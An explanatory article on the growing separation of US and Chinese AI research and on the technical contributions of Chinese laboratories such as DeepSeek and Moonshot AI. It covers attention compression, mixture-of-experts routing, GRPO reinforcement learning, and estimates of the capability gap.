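# Chinese AI research advances and the separation of Western and non-Western research communities

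## What research decoupling means and who the main developers are

Research decoupling is the loss of links between research communities, such as joint papers, movement of people, shared conferences, and access to each other's models and methods. In artificial intelligence (AI), the term mostly concerns the United States and China, which publish the most AI research and build nearly all of the most capable models. Their scientists worked together increasingly closely until the late 2010s. Since then, governments, conferences and companies on both sides have restricted contact. Over the same period, Chinese companies have become a major source of new AI methods and of models that anyone can download.

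### How a language model is made

Most of the models in question are large language models, programs that take in text and continue it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each is a neural network made of many layers of simple processing units. Every connection between units has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Weights make up nearly all of a model's parameters. A new network starts with random weights and produces gibberish until training adjusts the weights.

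Developers do this in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they feed the network a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet, and an algorithm changes the weights slightly whenever the network predicts the next token badly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Pretraining produces a base model, which has absorbed a lot of information but is not yet much use as an assistant.

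The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it further on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model to produce more answers that earn high rewards. Sometimes the reward reflects human raters' preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the answer instead, for example by running code against tests. This method has been important in developing "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers can also use distillation, training one model on the outputs of another.

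The division into stages matters for decoupling because the stages need different resources. Pretraining depends heavily on chips, so rules about chip sales affect it most. Post-training needs less computing power and more skilled labour, and knowledge of how to do it can spread through papers or through researchers themselves. Bengio and colleagues report that since early 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and extra computing at the time of use, and less from making models larger.

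### Open-weight and closed models

A finished model is a very large file of numbers, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run it. The file for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model released in April 2026, takes up 865 gigabytes, according to *DeepSeek V4* (Willison, 2026).

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. A closed model's weights stay on the servers of the developer or a licensed host, and outsiders use the model by sending requests to those servers. Bengio and colleagues describe a finer, seven-level scale, from models that no outsider can use to full publication of weights, training data and code without restrictions. DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 4 are both at the fifth level, where the weights are public but the training data and training code are not. Journalists and companies often call such models "open source". People's Daily's *China's homegrown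 large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) acknowledges that this phrase is loose and mainly means open weights when applied to AI models.

A university or company that has a model's weights can study its internals, adapt it to a minority language, or use it on confidential data without sending that data to anyone. It can also remove the safeguards that the developer trained in. The developer cannot recall the file or make users install a corrected version. The developer of a closed model keeps control over all of this and can refuse customers from a particular country.

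### The main developers

Six companies make most of the Chinese models that researchers abroad discuss.

- DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, makes a numbered series of general models (V3, V4) and the reasoning model R1. By the account of Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*, it was raising at least $12 billion in October 2026, with the technology group Tencent among its backers.
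- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, makes Qwen, a large family of open-weight models.
- Moonshot AI, a start-up under Yang Zhilin, makes Kimi. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) records the arrival of its flagship on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in November 2026; People's Daily describes that model as the largest open-weight model in the world.
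- Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, makes the GLM series.
- MiniMax, which trades on the Hong Kong stock exchange, makes language models and also H3, which generates video with sound.
- ByteDance, the parent company of TikTok, makes the Doubao models and the video generator Seedance.

Meituan, a company most Chinese people know for food delivery, also has a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, according to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*.

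Chinese developers are usually compared with the American companies OpenAI (GPT models and ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and Meta (Llama). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models closed. The difference in openness between Chinese and American developers is only a tendency, however. Meta has published the weights of its Llama models for years, and in August 2025 OpenAI released its first open-weight models since 2019.

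A model's total parameter count is, by itself, a poor guide to its running cost or performance. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, a network that sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, so it uses only 49 billion parameters, about 3 per cent, for each token.

### A short timeline

The United States and China normalised relations in 1979 and signed a Science and Technology Agreement the same year. Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* reports that joint papers grew at double-digit annual rates from 2005, peaked in 2017 and then declined. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations named there. In October 2022 Washington began to bar sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of key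 equipment for making them. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and many observers concluded that a Chinese laboratory could come close to the American frontier on a small budget. On 27 January 2025 shares in Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips used for AI, fell 17 per cent. NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap* called it the biggest one-day loss of value for any US company. DeepSeek previewed V4 on 24 April 2026, and Gordon's *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices* (2026) reported that the model had "full support" from Huawei's chips. On 16 July Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model of 2.8 trillion parameters, and it published the weights soon afterwards. R1 had drawn attention partly because it was cheap, but *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that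 Moonshot did not price K3 as a discount product.

### The four channels

Links between research communities run through people, through papers and conferences, through weights, and through access to models.

People carry unwritten knowledge, such as which experiments failed and how to keep a large training run stable. They move abroad as students, employees and visitors, and some return home. The Quincy Institute reports that since 2018 more Chinese students and scholars have returned from the United States than have left for it, reversing the pattern of the previous four decades. Papers and conferences spread methods in a form that others can check. Published weights let outsiders examine and build on a finished model, even when its makers have explained little. Access to models means being able to open an account with a closed service, test it, build on it and collect its answers.

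The channels differ in how many parties have to agree. A joint paper or a job needs consent at both ends, often from governments as well. Publication needs only one side's consent, and everyone else can then read the paper or download the file. For example, the first few layers of DeepSeek's V4 assign tokens to sub-networks by a fixed rule called hash routing. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) credits the technique to Roller and colleagues, who published it in 2021 while at Facebook. DeepSeek could use it without any Facebook researcher working with the company or knowing of it, so rules against joint work don't prevent this kind of borrowing.

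Research decoupling is also distinct from trade decoupling, the separation of markets and supply chains. Two doctoral students at the University of Manchester, writing for the Internet Governance Project, explain why a full trade separation is hard to achieve. Samsung assembles its smartphones in Vietnam, but capacitors and other critical components still come from China. The students say the US government has focused on critical components and research collaboration because restricting these is a quicker and more direct way to slow China down. A ban on selling chips is a trade measure, but it also affects research, because a laboratory without chips cannot run large experiments even if it can read foreign papers.

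### Collaboration, dependence and divergence

The same two writers divide technological decoupling into three dimensions. Collaboration falls when researchers in the two countries work together less. Dependence falls when one country's researchers have less need of the other's results and components. Divergence grows when the two countries take different technical paths, perhaps until their standards and tools are no longer compatible. These changes can happen separately, though public debate tends to treat them as one process. A country can lose its joint projects and still rely on foreign ideas, and two countries that never collaborate can still arrive at the same designs.

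*Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*, by the economists Han, Jiang and Mei (2026), uses patent citations to measure integration and dependence separately. It computes how often Chinese patents cite American ones relative to Chinese ones, and how often American patents cite Chinese ones relative to American ones. Decoupling is complete if both ratios are 0, meaning that neither country's patents cite the other's, and integration is complete if both are 1, meaning that inventors cite the other country's patents as often as their own. In between, the average of the two ratios shows how integrated the countries are, and the difference shows how one-sided the relationship is.

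Suppose, for example, that the Chinese ratio is 0.6 and the American ratio is 0.2. Integration is then 0.4, and the gap of 0.4 indicates that China relies on American technology much more than the United States relies on Chinese technology. If the ratios later rise to 0.7 and 0.5, integration rises to 0.6 and the gap shrinks to 0.2, so the countries have become more integrated while China has become less dependent.

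Han and colleagues found that U.S.-China technological integration rose steadily from 2000 to 2021, while China's dependence on American technology climbed until about 2009 and then declined. The trends were less smooth within individual fields. *Mapping U.S.-China Technology Decoupling and Dependence*, a summary of an earlier version of the study from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, reports that newer fields generally showed more decoupling and a steeper drop in dependence. Yet when a field decoupled further, China's dependence in that field tended to rise again a few years later, which suggests that China had difficulty doing without American technology.

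*AI Patents in the United States and China* (Fang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) examined American AI patents up to 2023 and Chinese ones from 2010 to 2023, and found little sign of decoupling. Chinese inventors still drew heavily on recent American work, American inventors drew less on Chinese work, and the mix of subfields was broadly similar in the two countries. There is more evidence of separation in research papers. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) compared the number of links between countries with the number expected from each country's total activity. Joint papers and citations between the United States and China grew between 2000 and 2021, but fell further and further short of the expected number.

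These findings are compatible, since two research systems can exchange more each year and still exchange less than their growth would predict. Much of the disagreement over whether decoupling is happening arises because writers use different baselines. The patent data are also limited because they stop in 2023, before DeepSeek's best-known releases, and because many language-model methods appear in technical reports and are never patented.

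A single model can show divergence in one respect and not in another. The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’* relays a report that DeepSeek tuned V4 for chips from Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese firm, and gave no early access to Nvidia or its American competitor AMD. That is a step towards separate hardware. Three months later, according to Liu (2026), in *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements*, DeepSeek made the smaller V4-Flash work with Responses, OpenAI's format for sending requests to a model, and with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. DeepSeek thus chose to fit in with an American company in how programmers use the model.

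### Why "Western" and "non-Western" are rough labels

Many researchers at American laboratories come from China, and a laboratory's nationality is a poor guide to where its staff grew up or studied. Institutions have also connected the two research communities. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) gives the example of Microsoft Research Asia, which Bill Gates set up in 1998. Its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded 01.AI, a Chinese developer of open models.

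Whole countries are hard to place too. Gallo and colleagues grouped the 30 most productive countries in AI research by how their ties to the United States and China had shifted since 2000. The United Kingdom and Germany had moved closer to the United States and away from China. South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan had moved closer to China and away from the United States, as had Poland, a member of both NATO and the European Union. Japan, France, Canada and Israel had moved closer to both. The measure tracks change from 2000 to 2021, so it does not show which side a country is closer to today, let alone its political loyalty.

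Companies from South Korea (LG and Naver) and the United Arab Emirates (G42) reviewed drafts of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but the list of industry reviewers includes none of the six Chinese developers. By that standard, both countries belong with the West. In late 2025, however, Singapore's national AI programme released a model for Southeast Asian languages built on Alibaba's Qwen. The labels "Western" and "non-Western" are most accurate for the leading American and Chinese companies and less reliable for developers elsewhere.

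## What DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories added to AI methods

Chinese laboratories have published new methods for almost every stage of building and running a language model. Most of these methods save memory or computing time, and most improve on earlier work from Google, Microsoft, Nvidia or American universities. The best known come from DeepSeek. When DeepSeek developed its reasoning model R1, it could not build on the training method for OpenAI's earlier reasoning model because OpenAI had kept it secret. DeepSeek worked out its own method and published it.

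### Multi-head latent attention

Language models draw on earlier text using a mechanism called attention. At each layer, the model computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens, then averages their values, giving the best matches the most weight. Many "heads" do this in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, so the model stores them in a "KV cache" instead of recomputing them. The cache grows with every token, and in long conversations it can fill a chip's memory and limit how many users the chip serves at once.

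DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention (MLA) with its V2 model in 2024 and kept it in V3. Each layer multiplies the token's internal vector by a matrix to get a much shorter vector, which it caches in place of the full keys and values. Two more matrices reconstruct keys and values for all the heads from the short vector when the model needs them. Training sets all three matrices and so determines which information the short vector keeps. A separate short key, which all heads share, records the token's position.

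With the sizes given in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), multi-head latent attention (MLA) shrinks the key-value cache by a factor of about 57. V3 has 128 heads, each with a key and a value of 128 numbers, so ordinary attention would store 128 × 128 × 2 = 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. MLA stores 576, of which 512 are for the compressed vector and 64 for the position key. V3 has 61 layers and accepts texts of up to 128K (131,072) tokens. At two bytes per number, a text of that length needs about 9.2 gigabytes of cache with MLA and about 524 gigabytes without it.

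The 57-fold saving is relative to ordinary attention, which few large models still used by then, so the advance on normal practice was smaller. In 2019 Noam Shazeer of Google had proposed letting all heads share one key and one value, and in 2023 other Google researchers proposed sharing within groups of heads. A common configuration with eight groups stores 2,048 numbers per token and layer, and MLA stores a little over a quarter as many. The older methods save memory by making heads share identical keys and values, whereas MLA can rebuild different ones for each head. DeepSeek reports that quality stays comparable to that of ordinary attention. MLA was therefore a new method in a line of work that Google had started.

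### Many small experts

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are used for each token. Google's GShard had used the same principle at large scale in 2020. In each mixture-of-experts layer, the model scores how well each expert suits the token, sends the token to the highest-scoring experts, and adds their outputs, weighted by score.

DeepSeek made the experts smaller and more numerous, and it set one aside to process every token. V3 has 256 ordinary experts per layer and picks eight of them for each token, which allows about 400 trillion combinations. Smaller experts can specialise more, and the shared expert handles what all tokens have in common, so the others need not each learn it.

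Routing can go wrong if the model sends most tokens to a few experts, because the rest learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse at predicting text. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a bias, a number added to its score only when the model chooses experts. After each training step, the software slightly lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones. Suppose two experts score 0.70 and 0.68 for a token, and the first has a bias of −0.03 because it is overloaded. Its adjusted score is 0.67, so the token goes to the second. The output still uses the second expert's original score of 0.68, so balancing the load does not distort the calculation. DeepSeek calls the method "auxiliary-loss-free", although V3 also kept a very small penalty against extreme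 imbalance within a single text.

Other developers have continued the move to more and smaller experts. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tests AI hardware, lists Kimi K3 as having 896 ordinary experts and two shared ones, with 16 active per token.

DeepSeek also trained V3 to predict the next two tokens at each position instead of only the next one. DeepSeek credits this idea to Gloeckle and colleagues at Meta, but changed it so that the second prediction builds on the first. The extra predictions give the model more to learn from in the same text. After training, they can also serve as drafts that the main model checks, which speeds up text generation.

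### Training with 8-bit numbers

Developers usually train language models with 16-bit or 32-bit numbers. Using 8 bits doubles the theoretical speed of the main calculations and saves memory, but an 8-bit number can take only 256 values. Software has to rescale the data to fit the smaller range, and one unusually large value can shrink the rest so much that they round to zero.

DeepSeek's engineers rescaled the data in groups of 128 numbers for the signals passing through the network and blocks of 128 by 128 for the weights, so that an extreme value would harm only its own group. They found that their Nvidia H800 chips kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up products, which caused errors of nearly 2 per cent in one test. They fixed this by moving the running totals to 32-bit storage after every 128 additions. On two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the training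 error stayed within 0.25 per cent of that of 16-bit training.

DeepSeek's 8-bit training was more engineering than invention. Several groups had already trained with 8-bit numbers, and DeepSeek notes that its way of grouping them closely resembles "microscaling" formats, which Nvidia had said its next chips would support. DeepSeek says it was the first to show that the approach works on an extremely large model. Its work on communication between chips was also more engineering than invention. With its experts spread over many machines, V3 would have spent about as long moving data as computing, so the engineers scheduled the two to happen at the same time.

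### What V3 cost

DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million. It assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour and counted 2.788 million chip-hours, of which 2.664 million went to pretraining, 119,000 to extending the length of text the model accepts and 5,000 to post-training. Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took just under two months on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800 chips.

The technical report states that this figure covers only the final training run. It excludes earlier research and trial experiments, which would include the two smaller models that DeepSeek trained to test 8-bit numbers. It also excludes salaries and the cost of training the R1-series model whose reasoning DeepSeek distilled into V3. Others often repeated the figure without this qualification. For example, the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) gives V3's cost as about $5.5 million without mentioning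 the exclusions. The figure is good evidence that the final run was efficient, since anyone can roughly check the chip-hours against the model's size and the amount of training text. But it is not comparable with the hundreds of millions of dollars that Bengio and colleagues give for developing a leading system from scratch.

### Group relative policy optimisation

Reinforcement learning needs a way to judge whether an answer was better or worse than the model's usual answers. OpenAI introduced the standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), in 2017. PPO trains a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict the reward, and compares the actual reward with the prediction. The second network takes a lot of memory and computation, and its predictions are hard to learn because language models usually receive a reward only at the end of an answer.

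In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), DeepSeek researchers removed the second network. Their method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model answer the same question several times and compares the answers with one another. If answer *i* earns the reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If one of four answers is right, and the right answer scores 1 and the wrong ones 0, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives the right answer an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong answer about −0.58. Training then makes every token of the right answer more likely and every token of the wrong answers less likely. To keep the changes small, the method caps how far one update can shift a token's probability and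 penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference copy of itself.

The formula adjusts to difficulty, so the model learns most from rare successes and rare failures. If three of the four answers are right, each right one gets +0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. If all four are right or all four are wrong, the model learns nothing, so DAPO, a later version from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards such groups. Alibaba's Qwen team produced another variant, GSPO, which applies the cap to whole answers instead of single tokens.

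DeepSeek first tried GRPO on a model with 7 billion parameters, using about 144,000 mathematics questions and 64 answers to each. Accuracy rose from 82.9 to 88.2 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent on MATH, a set of competition problems. It also rose on Chinese tests that were not used in this stage of training. In this experiment, another network scored the answers. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes the version that became common later, in which a program checks each answer and the reward depends on whether it is right or wrong.

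GRPO compares an answer with the average of its group, an idea already established in statistics. Researchers at the Canadian company Cohere proposed a similar method for language models in the same month as DeepSeek. GRPO was a useful simplification that DeepSeek published early and then showed to work on a far larger model.

### R1-Zero and R1

OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to work through problems in long chains of thought, and that accuracy rose with more training and with more time to think. It did not publish the algorithm or the training data. DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model, R1-Lite, on 20 November 2024, about ten weeks after o1, and the full R1 on 20 January 2025 (DeepSeek, 2025).

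DeepSeek's report on R1 describes two models. To make R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to V3's base model, without first showing it any worked solutions. A program rewarded correct final answers and the use of a set format. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. The model's answers became longer during training, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had given it examples of this. However, its answers were hard to read and mixed languages.

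DeepSeek corrected these faults in R1. Its researchers trained the base model on several thousand readable solutions, then applied reinforcement learning. They used the resulting model to produce about 600,000 reasoning examples, keeping only good ones, and added about 200,000 examples of writing and other general tasks. They then trained a model on this collection and ran a final round of reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME 2024, against 79.2 per cent for o1.

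A revised version of the report appeared in *Nature* in September 2025 and put the cost of this training at $294,000, again at $2 per chip-hour. This covers turning V3's base model into R1-Zero and R1, but not training the base model. Adding V3's $5.576 million brings the total for all the final runs to about $5.9 million.

R1 replicated o1's result, although no recipe had been published for DeepSeek to copy. OpenAI had shown that the approach worked, which is valuable information for a competitor deciding how to use its chips. Moonshot AI also acted on it, and describes its Kimi k1.5, also from January 2025, as an "o1-level" reasoning model. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle had already described and named the method of training with rewards from a checking program in November 2024. R1-Zero added a scientific finding by showing publicly that simple rewards for correct answers, applied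 to a strong enough base model, could produce long reasoning without human examples.

With V4, DeepSeek changed how it uses reinforcement learning. It trained separate specialist models in mathematics, coding and other fields with GRPO, then merged them by on-policy distillation. In this technique, the final model generates its own answers and is trained to bring its predictions closer to the specialists' at each step. *DeepSeek-V4* credits earlier work on the technique, including a 2025 publication by Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up. Alibaba's Qwen3, released in April 2025, combined quick and slow answers in one model and let users limit the length of its reasoning. Anthropic had released a model with a similar choice two months earlier.

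### Reading a million tokens

MLA makes each token's entry in the cache smaller, but the model still compares every new token with all earlier ones. With a million tokens of context, producing one token takes a million comparisons per head in each layer. DeepSeek addressed this problem in V3.2 in late 2025 with DeepSeek Sparse Attention. A small component, the indexer, gives each earlier token a rough relevance score, and the main attention uses only the tokens with the highest scores. The indexer still has to score every earlier token, but this takes much less computation than full attention.

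V4 combined selection with compression by alternating two kinds of layer. In the first kind, the entries of a few neighbouring tokens are merged into one using learned weights, and the indexer then selects from the merged entries. The second kind merges much longer stretches and reads all of the results. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) reports that in the smaller V4-Flash, 21 layers select 512 entries each and 20 layers read a cache compressed 128 to 1. For a million-token text, each of those 20 layers reads about 7,800 entries. All of these layers also read the most recent tokens uncompressed, because nearby words usually matter most and merging loses some of their detail.

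DeepSeek estimates that, with a context of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent of the computation per token and 10 per cent of the cache that V3.2 needs. V4-Flash needs 10 per cent of the computation and 7 per cent of the cache. Part of these savings comes from using number formats with fewer bits.

The overall design of V4's attention is DeepSeek's own, but many of the components came from elsewhere. It uses Shazeer's shared keys and values from 2019. It also uses an "attention sink", a learned term that lets an attention head attend to almost nothing, which DeepSeek credits to OpenAI and to Xiao and colleagues. V4 can read a million tokens. Google's Gemini could already do this in 2024, but Google did not publish how it worked. DeepSeek gave other developers a method that takes little compute and that they could copy.

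### Residual connections and the Muon optimiser

In most modern networks, each layer adds its output to its input and passes on the sum. This residual connection, which researchers at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory introduced in 2015, lets information pass through many layers without fading. ByteDance researchers later proposed hyper-connections, which replace the single path with several parallel ones that the model learns to mix:

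X(next) = B·X + C·F(A·X).

Here X holds the parallel paths and F is the layer. A selects what goes into the layer, C distributes what comes out, and B mixes the paths. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when it stacked many such layers. This is probably because amplification by B compounds from layer to layer. If B amplifies the signal by 10 per cent in each layer, the signal grows about 300-fold over 60 layers.

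DeepSeek's version, manifold-constrained hyper-connections, requires the matrix B to have no negative entries and each of its rows and columns to add up to 1. Such a matrix can redistribute a signal between the paths but cannot amplify it. Multiplying two of these matrices gives another of the same kind, so the guarantee holds at any depth. The software enforces the rule by rescaling the columns and then the rows, 20 times. This mathematical fix made a competitor's idea usable in a model with 1.6 trillion parameters.

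The Muon optimiser, an algorithm for adjusting a model's weights during training, began in the United States, where Keller Jordan and colleagues published it in 2024 as an alternative to AdamW, the usual choice. The update to each matrix of weights consists of independent directions with different strengths. If one direction has a strength of 10 and another 0.1, an unmodified update moves the weights a hundred times further in the first than in the second. Muon sets all strengths to about 1, so that training also makes progress in directions with weak signals.

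Computing this exactly would be slow. V4 approximates it by applying the formula ax + bx³ + cx⁵ to each strength x ten times. The coefficients for the first eight rounds raise small values quickly, but they would turn a 1 into about 0.70. For the last two rounds, DeepSeek uses coefficients of 2, −1.5 and 0.5, which leave 1 unchanged.

Moonshot AI showed that Muon, an optimiser invented in the United States, works at the scale of large language models. Its Moonlight project added a term that keeps weights from growing too large and adjusted the size of the updates so that developers could keep their AdamW settings. Moonshot then used the method to train Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model released in July 2025. According to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a set of notes on the model's technical report, this needed one addition, QK-Clip, which keeps the match scores between queries and keys from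 becoming too large. DeepSeek adopted Moonshot's adjustments for V4 but left out QK-Clip, because V4 already normalises its queries and keys.

### The newest models

Moonshot's Kimi K3 handles long texts differently. Most of its layers use Kimi Delta Attention, which replaces the growing cache with a fixed-size store that the model updates after each token. The method refines Gated DeltaNet, a design by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Nvidia. A fixed-size store loses some detail, so K3 keeps a form of MLA in 24 of its 93 layers. K3 also has "attention residuals", which let a layer draw selectively on earlier layers. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* puts the extra computation for these at about 4 per cent in training and 2 per cent in use.

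Moonshot says these changes, together with sparser experts and better data, made training about 2.5 times as efficient as for its previous model, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. This combined figure does not show how much any one method contributed.

Laboratories now copy each other's components within months. Raschka says the compressed expert layers in K3 are essentially those of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, an American open-weight model. In November 2026, Moonshot replaced the MLA layers with DeepSeek Sparse Attention in K3.1 Pro, so each query attends to at most 2,048 earlier positions. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash combines Kimi Delta Attention with DeepSeek's sparse attention and constrained hyper-connections.

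DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash in September 2026. AI agents, which use tools over many steps, read far more text than they write, and the new design reduces the computation needed for reading. The network has 40 layers. Nearly all of the input goes through only the first 20, and the model uses the output of layer 20 to compute most of what the upper 20 layers need to store. It therefore uses 8 billion of the main network's 552 billion parameters per token when reading and 16 billion when writing. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) credits the idea to YOCO, a 2024 design by researchers at Microsoft and Tsinghua University.

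*Context Compaction for World Models* (2026) points out that splitting the network this way saves computation but not cache memory. The memory savings come from having each group of layers share one set of cache entries and from storing those entries in about 4 bits per number. Apart from a small fixed store for recent tokens, the cache takes 890 bytes per token, or 0.89 gigabytes for a million tokens. V3's design would need about 70 gigabytes for the same text at two bytes per number. Later layers also search only about 16,000 positions selected by an earlier layer. Producing a token with a million tokens of context therefore takes only a quarter more computation than with 4,000.

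V4.1-Flash has another 196 billion parameters in a component called Engram, a set of large tables in which the model looks up entries using the last two to four tokens. The tables can store common phrases and facts without using the network's capacity for computation. Because the tokens alone determine which entries to look up, the system can fetch them in advance from ordinary memory, which is cheaper than memory on the AI chip.

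Architecture only partly explains why the newer models are better. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* describes how a July 2026 update to V4-Flash, which involved further fine-tuning but no change to the model's design, overtook the larger V4-Pro in independent tests. DeepSeek says that post-training for V4.1-Flash used no new algorithm and that the important changes were in the data, particularly automated systems that generate tasks for agents to practise on. In September, DeepSeek (2026) announced that it was phasing out V4-Pro in favour of the smaller model.

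### Who adopted these methods outside China

Among these methods, GRPO's adoption by other developers is the best documented. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) attributes its popularity to its efficiency and to R1's success. Meta researchers used it in February 2025 in SWE-RL, which trained a Llama model to repair software. That June, the French company Mistral used a modified version for its first reasoning model, Magistral. Both teams published descriptions of their training that named GRPO.

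Developers outside China have also adopted latent attention. The South Korean company SK Telecom built A.X K1, a 519-billion-parameter model, in about four months with government funding. According to *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), the model uses MLA and has 61 layers, as V3 does. Each layer has 192 ordinary experts, eight of which are active, and one shared expert. Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, also follows V3's layout closely but has fewer and larger experts.

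Similar designs are not always evidence of borrowing. Like DeepSeek's models, Meta's Llama 4 has a shared expert, but Microsoft researchers had published a comparable arrangement in 2022. Meta could have taken the idea from that work or arrived at it independently.

American engineers have also put much work into running Chinese models, which is a weaker form of adoption than building with their methods. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) tracks this work after V4's release. Two widely used open-source programs for serving models, vLLM and SGLang, supported V4-Pro on Nvidia chips from the first day. Nvidia's own software did not, because its code for the constrained hyper-connections assumed a layer width of 4,096, while V4-Pro's is 7,168. For more than a week it could produce invalid text without crashing, until Shan and colleagues supplied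 a fix. AMD engineers made the model run over 100 times faster on AMD chips within 26 days. Such code makes it easier for Western developers to use the same components in new models.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the architecture or training methods of their strongest models. They can read the reports that Chinese laboratories publish, but outsiders cannot tell which ideas they have used. The documented cases of borrowing therefore come from companies that publish their methods, and these cases probably understate how much Western developers have taken from Chinese work.

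## How far Chinese models are behind American ones, and the part chips play

Efficient methods have brought Chinese models close to the best American ones. Estimates of the gap published in 2026 range from about six weeks to ten months, mainly because testers measure different things. Part of the gap is due to chips, since Chinese laboratories have much less computing power than American ones and Nvidia needs an American licence to ship its best chips to China.

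### How testers turn a gap into months

The simplest way to measure the gap is to time how long a follower takes to reach a fixed score after the leader does. OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, was the first model to pass certain score levels on several tests. DeepSeek's R1 passed some of the same levels on 20 January 2025, 4.3 months later. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis by the team that runs the private coding test WeirdML, collects about 110 such intervals from 17 tests.

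These intervals are backward-looking gaps, which measure how long ago the leaders were at the follower's present level. A forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leaders' present level, and it remains a forecast until the follower gets there. The two are equal if both sides improve at the same steady rate, but the forward-looking gap is longer if the leaders improve faster. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) uses trend lines to estimate that Chinese models were about 6 months behind in July 2026. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and the same trend lines projected that Chinese models would match it in March 2027, 11 months later.

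A gap in months also depends on how fast the leading models are improving. On the scale that scaling01 used, Anthropic's models were gaining 25 points a year and OpenAI's 14. A deficit of 8 points is less than 4 months of progress at Anthropic's pace and almost 7 at OpenAI's. If the leaders speed up, the time since they were at the follower's current level can shrink even though the follower is no closer in ability.

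Two models rarely score exactly the same, so analysts estimate the gap either by placing the trailing model's score between those of two earlier models or by comparing trend lines. scaling01 placed Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026, between OpenAI models from 5 February and 5 March, a gap of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Trend lines are less sensitive to the timing of single releases, but they can hide a sudden change of pace.

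### CAISI's measurements

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, combines many tests using item response theory (IRT). Psychologists developed this method for human examinations. It estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty on one scale. In the one-parameter version that CAISI uses, a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

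P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model's odds of success on a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are e^(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model succeeds half the time. A more able model's odds are therefore higher than a weaker model's by the same factor on every task.

In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) gave the model a score of 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260, on a scale where every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12.5 times V4 Pro's. GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93 per cent of the time on tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time, and about 58 per cent of the time on tasks that V4 Pro solves one time in ten. In later reports CAISI describes the scale as 400 points for a tenfold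 increase in odds, which would make the factor about 14 instead of 12.5.

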